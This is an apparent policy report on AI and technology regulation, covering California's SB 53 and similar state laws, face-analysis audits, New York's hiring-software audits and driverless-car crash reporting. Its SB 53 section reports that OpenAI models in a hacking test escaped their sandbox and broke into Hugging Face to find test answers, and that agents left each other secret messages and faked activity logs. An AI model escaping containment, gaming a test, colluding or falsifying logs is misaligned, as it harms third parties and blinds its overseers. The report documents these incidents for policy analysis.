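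In a hypothetical example with no regulation, the model maker brings the product to a safety level of 5 and the specialist raises it to 8. A law then requires the specialist to reach at least 6. The model maker knows the specialist must reach 6 whatever it receives, so it cuts its own effort and delivers a model at level 2. The specialist has much more work and stops at the legal minimum, which leaves the product at 6 instead of 8. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies prevent this. Each company can then count on the other's contribution, and both safety and performance can end up higher than with no regulation or with rules for only one of them.

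*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such backfiring. Its author, Nikita Tsoy, attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, a product's safety depends on

$$k + n^{\rho},$$

where $n$ is the amount of safety data that the model maker collects, $k$ is the amount that the company building on the model adds, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The model maker's data count for less because they are less relevant to the particular product.

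Suppose $\rho = 0.5$ and companies building on the model find it profitable to reach a total of 100. If the model maker collects 400 items, these contribute 20, and each company adds 80. If a law makes the model maker collect 2,500 items, its contribution rises to 50, but the companies cut theirs to 50 and the total stays at 100. A law that instead requires a total of 150 from the finished product raises safety, because each company must add 130 to the model maker's original 20.

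The first law can still be worthwhile because it shifts costs from the other companies to the model maker. The model maker collects 2,100 more items, and each of the other companies collects 30 fewer. This is wasteful with ten companies, which save only 300 items between them, but 100 companies save 3,000. If an item costs everyone the same, the industry then gets equally safe products for less money. This supports placing duties on the few companies that make models, which can also afford the fixed costs far more easily than a ten-person start-up.

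Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that more safety data never make an AI model less useful. Even so, very strict rules in his model reduce profits, which may slow AI adoption.

The EU has so far put in place only part of the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues recommend. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those on high-risk systems won't start until December 2027. In Tsoy's model, rules that apply only to model makers mostly shift the cost of safety unless they demand more safety than the companies building on the models would have achieved anyway. The EU would risk the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe if it later relaxed the duties on model makers and kept only weak ones for everyone else.

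## Transparency laws for frontier developers

The EU places duties on both the companies that make AI models and those that build products on them, while three American states have passed laws that cover only the model makers. These state laws mostly require developers to disclose their safety practices. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 begins to apply the same day. All three let developers release models without government approval, so they are a good test of the burdens and benefits of a light legal requirement.

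### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that when the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold.

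*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it protects its model weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. The developer decides what the framework contains, but must comply with it. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

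With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card that includes this information is enough, and the developer can publish it on launch day, so SB 53 imposes no waiting period.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

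- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

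SB 53 also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing this protection.

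The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. A company with $500 million in revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so a single fine wouldn't justify delaying a launch by a day. The bad publicity from a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

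### How New York and Illinois differ

New York legislators rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026 to make it more like California's law, SB 53, and Illinois copied most of the revised act. The table is based on the comparison in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and California's deadlines and fines come from the text of SB 53.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
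| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

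The most important difference is that an independent auditor will check whether each large developer has complied, and a report on the audit will be published. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that California's legislature added a similar audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York dropped one after fierce opposition.

New York is still setting up its enforcement of the RAISE Act. The state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened registration for large developers on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Only SB 53 has a record to examine, and that record covers eleven months.

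### The predictions and the record

Most warnings before SB 53 passed were about state AI laws in general. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the Constitution bars states from placing "excessive burdens on interstate commerce" and that many state AI bills, including proposals in California, risked doing so. Eleven days before SB 53 was signed, Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that it must stop the "Europeanization of American Technology Policy" because national security and economic growth were at stake. OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about small companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

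SB 53 mostly avoids the problem OpenAI described. A start-up that trains a very large model but earns less than $500 million has to report incidents and publish a few basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and supported languages, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

Developers kept releasing models at a fast pace in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the law's second month, and Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June and had updated it twice by mid-November. The year's well-known delays had other causes. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview by choice, and the federal government ordered Fable 5 off the market and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A delay of a few days for paperwork might have gone unnoticed, but nothing in the record resembles the harm Thierer feared.

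No developer appears to have published how much money or staff time it spends complying with SB 53. The Future Society estimated that the EU's draft duties would cost about €1 million for a model like GPT-4. That figure is probably too high for California, because most of the money would go to testing that SB 53 doesn't prescribe. Even €1 million would be around 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

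OpenAI has described much larger costs, but from security work rather than disclosure. In August 2026 it said that stronger controls on training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, now wanted the law to require monitoring and stronger security during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said this could create a "moat" that protects OpenAI from newer rivals, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway. OpenAI's description is the best indication so far of what a stricter law might cost, and it suggests the cost could be substantial.

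### The hack that OpenAI didn't have to report

OpenAI was asking for these changes because its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

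At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either. Two of the law's four kinds of incident require that someone be hurt, and the hack apparently hurt nobody. It could have qualified under a third kind if it had done $1 billion of damage, but nothing suggests that it did.

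The remaining kind, deception, requires neither injury nor damage. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law leaves that largely open to dispute.

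GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned about these incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that were breached. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack. EU rules cover a wider range of harms than SB 53, so the gap comes from how California defined an incident, not from a weakness of reporting duties in general.

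Customers would have learned little even from a reportable incident. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. Johnson (2025), a reporter for CalMatters, noted before the law took effect that the summary would be anonymized, so readers won't learn which models were involved. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that New York's reports will also be exempt from its records law. The secrecy may make companies franker with officials, but it prevents customers from comparing developers' safety records.

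The hack counts against a claim made in 2024 by eight members of Congress, who called the dangers behind SB 1047, SB 53's stricter predecessor, "hypothetical". They urged Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face hack. The bill might have brought auditors into OpenAI earlier, but nobody can know whether they would have found the flaw that the models exploited.

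*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Developers design their own precautions and disclose them, and governments check the claims. By that standard, the missing report on the Hugging Face hack is a serious failure, because policymakers need this kind of evidence. Singer and colleagues still call the law "a critical first step", but they want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They are well informed but not all disinterested, because one has since joined Anthropic and another now works for the office that receives the incident reports.

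In September, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent verification, auditors inside the companies, kill switches and broader incident reports (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The recommendations were due on November 16. SB 53 contributed little to the order, because the incidents that preceded it became public without the law.

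### The first accusation under SB 53

More promisingly, SB 53 lets outsiders accuse a developer of breaking the law when it breaks its own safety promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of this in February 2026, days after the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model whose launch OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but turned on the related cybersecurity safeguards anyway. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also called for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put these in place.

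OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when a model can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

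The Midas Project could have compared the model with OpenAI's framework without SB 53, since OpenAI had published its framework before any law required one. The law added the possibility of a fine. SB 53 could also delay a product, even though it has no waiting period. If a court had agreed with the Midas Project before the launch, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards first or change its framework and explain why.

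SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks. The law firm Davis Polk warns that the law makes a company's published practices binding, which creates additional legal risk. A vague framework carries less of that risk than a precise one, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

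By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. Competition is a more obvious explanation than SB 53, and some of these changes may have come before the law, which lets companies make such changes if they publish and justify them.

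Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. That prediction has held up better than most about SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

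### Are developers disclosing more?

The best measure of disclosure across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power.

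Part of the decline comes from changes to the test. The researchers updated their criteria for the first time since 2023 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding companies can't explain Meta's fall, though the new criteria might explain some of it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

This edition appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law worked. It is useful as a baseline if the next edition keeps the same criteria. If scores for risk assessment rise while scores for subjects outside the law stay flat, SB 53 will be a likely cause. Computing power would be a better subject for this comparison than training data, because another California law, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53 and requires disclosures about training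 data.

### Cheap because it changes little?

SB 53 has cost little and had little visible effect, probably because it requires what the major developers were already doing. The legislature stated in the law that these developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Wiener promoted the bill as a way to "codify" what they had promised. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments, including six state bills, and found that bills close to industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. Legislators therefore selected for laws that were cheap to comply with, so we can learn little from SB 53 about what a more demanding law would cost.

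The strongest reply is that voluntary disclosure can decline, as Meta's score suggests. A legal minimum matters only when it exceeds what a company would do anyway, which can change from year to year. For example, a law requiring disclosure worth 45 points on the index would have added nothing to Meta's 60 in 2024, but 14 points to its 31 in 2025. The 45 is hypothetical, and the index covers many subjects that SB 53 doesn't. So a law with no effect in its first year may still be valuable later. It would also cost the company more then, because the company would be doing work it had wanted to stop.

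In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point. He reasons that AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The first is a good reason to prefer disclosure to detailed rules, but the second is less convincing because a developer can still rewrite its commitments.

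Supporters also say that SB 53 makes companies' published claims more trustworthy because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, so outsiders often can't tell whether a claim is false. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which should help.

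### Do three laws triple the burden?

The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns that every state defines AI differently and adds its own reports and audits, which makes the law more complex and slows experimentation. This objection is reasonable for state AI laws as a group, which cover everything from hiring to health care, but much weaker for these three, which share nearly identical definitions and requirements. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

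Because these duties overlap so closely, a developer's workload is closer to what the strictest law requires than to the sum of all three. One safety framework can serve every state, and a company that reports each incident within 72 hours will also meet California's usual 15-day limit. Registration, fees and legal advice do accumulate across states, and fines could too. If all three states fined a company for failing to report the same incident, the total could reach $3 million the first time and $7 million the next, though these sums would still be trivial for a company of this size.

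A fourth law with different definitions would weaken this argument, and so would federal action that left the states' role unclear. Congress is considering the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal proposal so far for frontier safety but thinks that, as written, its override is so broad that it would do more harm than good. If a federal standard instead left state laws in force, the states would let developers follow an equivalent federal rule in place of the state one. Illinois would accept such a rule only if it required audits at least as rigorous as those in the Illinois act, so under a federal law without them, developers would still have to pay for audits, the act's most demanding requirement.

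## Published error rates in face analysis and hiring software

SB 53 lets developers choose what they test and how, so customers can't easily compare the results. Outside researchers measured the error rates of three companies' face analysis products and published them in 2018, and within months all three had released more accurate versions. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish figures about their hiring software, but nobody has been able to tell whether the software has improved.

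### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Each company sold its software to other developers as part of a larger set of face-analysis tools, and none gave accuracy figures from standard tests in its documentation.

The standard tests might not have revealed the problem anyway. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one US government collection of photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. The table shows the percentage of each group that the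 software got wrong in spring 2017.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the photographs | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 100 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The overall error rate is an average of the four groups, weighted by their share of the photographs. For Microsoft it is

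$$0.213 \times 20.8 + 0.250 \times 6.0 + 0.233 \times 1.7 + 0.303 \times 0.0 = 6.3.$$

A buyer who saw only the 6.3% average error rate would not have known that the software failed on one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The average would have been lower in a collection with fewer darker-skinned women.

Poor photographs might have caused some of the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were good quality and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. On these portraits, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and made no other mistakes, so photograph quality can't explain most of the gap.

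The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017, and The New York Times published the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software within about two months of receiving the results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so within about six.

### The retest

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the software again and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

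| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |

The products became more accurate overall as well as fairer. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the photographs, so the 30.4-point drop in Face++'s error rate for them accounts for about 6.5 points of its 8.3-point overall drop. By the same calculation, gains for this group account for nearly three-quarters of Microsoft's overall improvement and about half of IBM's.

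The companies might have improved their software that year without any audit. Amazon and Kairos provide a rough comparison because they sold similar products in the same market, but nobody had published their error rates. In August 2018, their software still failed on darker-skinned women about as often as the three named companies' software had in 2017.

The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how much they had improved. Among the named companies, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women fell the least, by 17.7 points. To have improved as much, Amazon would have had to start at 49%, about what a coin toss would achieve, which is hard to believe of a commercial product. Kairos would have had to start at 40%, which is worse than any of the named companies but not absurd.

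The comparison group also had only two companies. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. If *Gender Shades* also prompted Kairos to start fixing its product, the comparison underestimates the audit's effect. The audit probably caused a large part of the improvement, though nobody can say how large.

The named companies may have tuned their software to this test. They never received the photographs, but *Gender Shades* described the collection well enough for others to rebuild it. IBM tested its new software on its own version of the collection and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Both figures may be correct, but only Raji and Buolamwini applied the same rule to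 every company.

Whether these products should be sold remained in dispute after their accuracy improved. In June 2020, after anti-racism protests across the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The audit had added to public criticism of the products, so it may have contributed to these restrictions as well as to the improvements in accuracy.

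### The government's continuing tests

*Gender Shades* tested one narrow task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests face recognition software, which checks whether two photographs show the same person or searches a database for a match. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST publishes the scores under each developer's name.

In December 2019 NIST published results by demographic group for 189 face recognition algorithms. When comparing two photographs, the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. But some algorithms that searched a database of 1.6 million FBI mugshots showed much smaller differences, and NIST found that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. That finding fits the results of the retest, but it doesn't prove that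 making an algorithm fairer makes it more accurate, because the best developers may simply do well at both.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the agency now compares groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about three in 100,000 pairs of different people produce a false match. It then calculates the false match rate for each of 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age groups and two sexes, and divides the highest rate by the lowest. An algorithm with 20 false matches per 100,000 pairs in its worst group and one in its best would have a ratio of 20, while one with equal rates in every group would have a ratio of 1. The two people in each pair share a sex, age group and region of birth, which makes them harder to tell apart than two strangers picked at random.

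Because every algorithm is tested the same way, buyers can compare products on fairness as easily as on accuracy, and sellers compete on both. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that the French company Idemia advertised in 2022 that its false match rates were nearly identical across groups. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that Idemia came first in most scenarios in NIST's latest test of database searches, including one with 12 million identities. IDEMIA Public Security says that its errors in the visa and border scenario fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry, and that it placed in the top tier for fairness in false positives. These descriptions come from the company, but NIST measured the results, so rivals and customers can check them.

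Patrick Grother of NIST describes the industry's progress as "broad durable gains" in a presentation with results up to 2026. We can't tell how much of this progress the public tests caused, because there is no untested group of companies to compare with. Better methods and more training data would have brought some of it anyway. But Idemia's advertising shows that at least one large seller expects customers to care about the scores.

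Grother also warns that customers may still be using old algorithms, so better scores don't always protect the public. Careless use can also cause harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. A better algorithm might have avoided the false match, but publishing error rates wouldn't have made the police look at the video.

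### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, after the city postponed it twice. An employer that uses software to score or screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

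The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*. If $s_g$ is the share of applicants in group $g$ whom the software selects, the ratio for that group is

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the share in the group that it selects most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies use, called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and may lead to an investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

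PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) found that the accounting firm's hiring software passed 86.22% of applicants of two or more races, the highest rate of any racial group, and 70.27% of Asian applicants, the lowest. The impact ratio for Asian applicants was therefore 0.81. It would have fallen below 0.8 if about 540 fewer of the 41,715 Asian applicants had passed. The auditor used earlier applications because PwC had not yet started using the software. The audit was complete on May 21, and PwC planned to introduce the software no earlier than June 17. The law may have delayed the introduction by a few weeks, unless PwC wasn't ready before then.

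An impact ratio is a poor measure of how good the software is. A useless program that picked candidates at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the rejected candidates could have done the job. For software that gives candidates a score, the law requires a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish an excellent ratio even if nearly everyone it interviews is a man.

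Missing data can change the result too. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example from Gerchick and colleagues didn't state their sex. If all were women and none advanced, the women's true rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. After allowing for people missing from the data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule. In PwC's audit, about 13% of the 95,715 original records don't appear in the comparison by race, partly because PwC removed incomplete applications and those it had set aside for manual review.

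Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the law's tests as a minimum. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to help employers comply, so they have a commercial interest in more thorough audits. The evidence above still supports their view.

### How many employers published anything

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

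The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, for example because the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor. Two companies can use the same program and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said that it didn't. Even PwC, which published its audit, reserves the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its software. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

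The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a related study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Some auditors' clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. A lawyer might well recommend keeping a bad audit private, since a low ratio could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines.

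A year later, publication was still rare. By early November 2024, after searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of it may fall outside the law. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results would have disappeared if the researchers hadn't saved them.

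The city has done little to find out who is breaking the law. New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. Neither figure covers companies that published nothing.

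Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints. But it said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It also declined to look for violations nobody had complained about or to find out why there were so few complaints, though candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

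The law may have reduced the use of hiring software without improving it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helps candidates depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit the recruiters.

### Why the results differed

*Gender Shades* put pressure on the companies that could fix the software, whereas Local Law 144 puts it on employers, most of which rent their software from a vendor and can't retrain it. An employer with a bad ratio will find it easiest to keep quiet, though it can also complain to the vendor or switch to another one.

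Switching hiring software is difficult because the audits don't allow a fair comparison between products. Buolamwini and Gebru gave every face analysis product the same photographs, but an impact ratio depends on who applied to a particular employer and how that employer used the software. One program could score 0.95 at a bank and 0.75 at a hospital. Companies that buy face recognition can find the NIST scores in one place, but the city keeps no central collection of hiring audits. Students who looked for the audits often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages.

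Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them makes these problems worse, but a disclosure scheme can work even when participation is voluntary. NIST's tests are also voluntary for developers, and a buyer can see that a face recognition product has no score and ask why. But a job candidate can't learn anything from a missing audit, because the employer may not use the kind of hiring software that the law covers.

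Face analysis was also an easier problem than hiring. Whether software classified a photograph correctly is usually a matter of fact, and the companies suggested that more varied training data helped to fix their errors. Who should have got a job is more open to dispute, so even a well-designed hiring audit might have improved products more slowly than *Gender Shades* did.

Wright and colleagues recommend that future laws cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and require audits to be posted in a standard format in a common repository. This would make missing audits visible and let employers compare vendors. Honest employers could still be sued over their own figures, so Wright and colleagues also raise the possibility of some legal protection for employers that publish. Publishing the ratios is meant to create pressure to fix biased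 tools, and too much protection would weaken that pressure.

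## Crash reports and permits for driverless taxis

Since 2021, the federal government has required companies that run driverless cars in the United States to report their crashes. Unlike New York's audit rule for hiring software, this order doesn't leave companies to decide whether it applies to them. California also requires companies to get permits before their cars may carry passengers without a driver. Cruise and Waymo operated in San Francisco under both the federal and California rules. Cruise lost its permits less than three months after getting the last of them, while Waymo became the country's largest driverless taxi service.

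### California's permits

California requires approval before sale, as medical regulators do. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver in the car, testing without one, and offering a commercial service, and a company must get them in that order. It also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing, to charge passengers.

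The DMV updated its rules on April 28, 2026. According to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (Covington, 2026), a company must now drive at least 100,000 test miles before it offers driverless rides in ordinary cars. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about four hours, but a start-up with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 100 days. The DMV can revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that police can now cite a company when its empty car breaks a traffic law.

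### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The agency served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, but the order doesn't set a safety standard or delay launches.

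At first, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They also had to report all other driverless car crashes, however slight. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also exempted crashes with less than about $1,000 of damage, unless the driverless car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the change would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

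The reports were never a large expense. NHTSA estimates that all companies together now spend 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million a year on them, down from 31,319 hours. With 110 companies, that averages roughly 175 hours and $22,000 each. A single report takes about two hours and costs around $250.

### The end of Cruise

On August 10, 2023, the utilities commission allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

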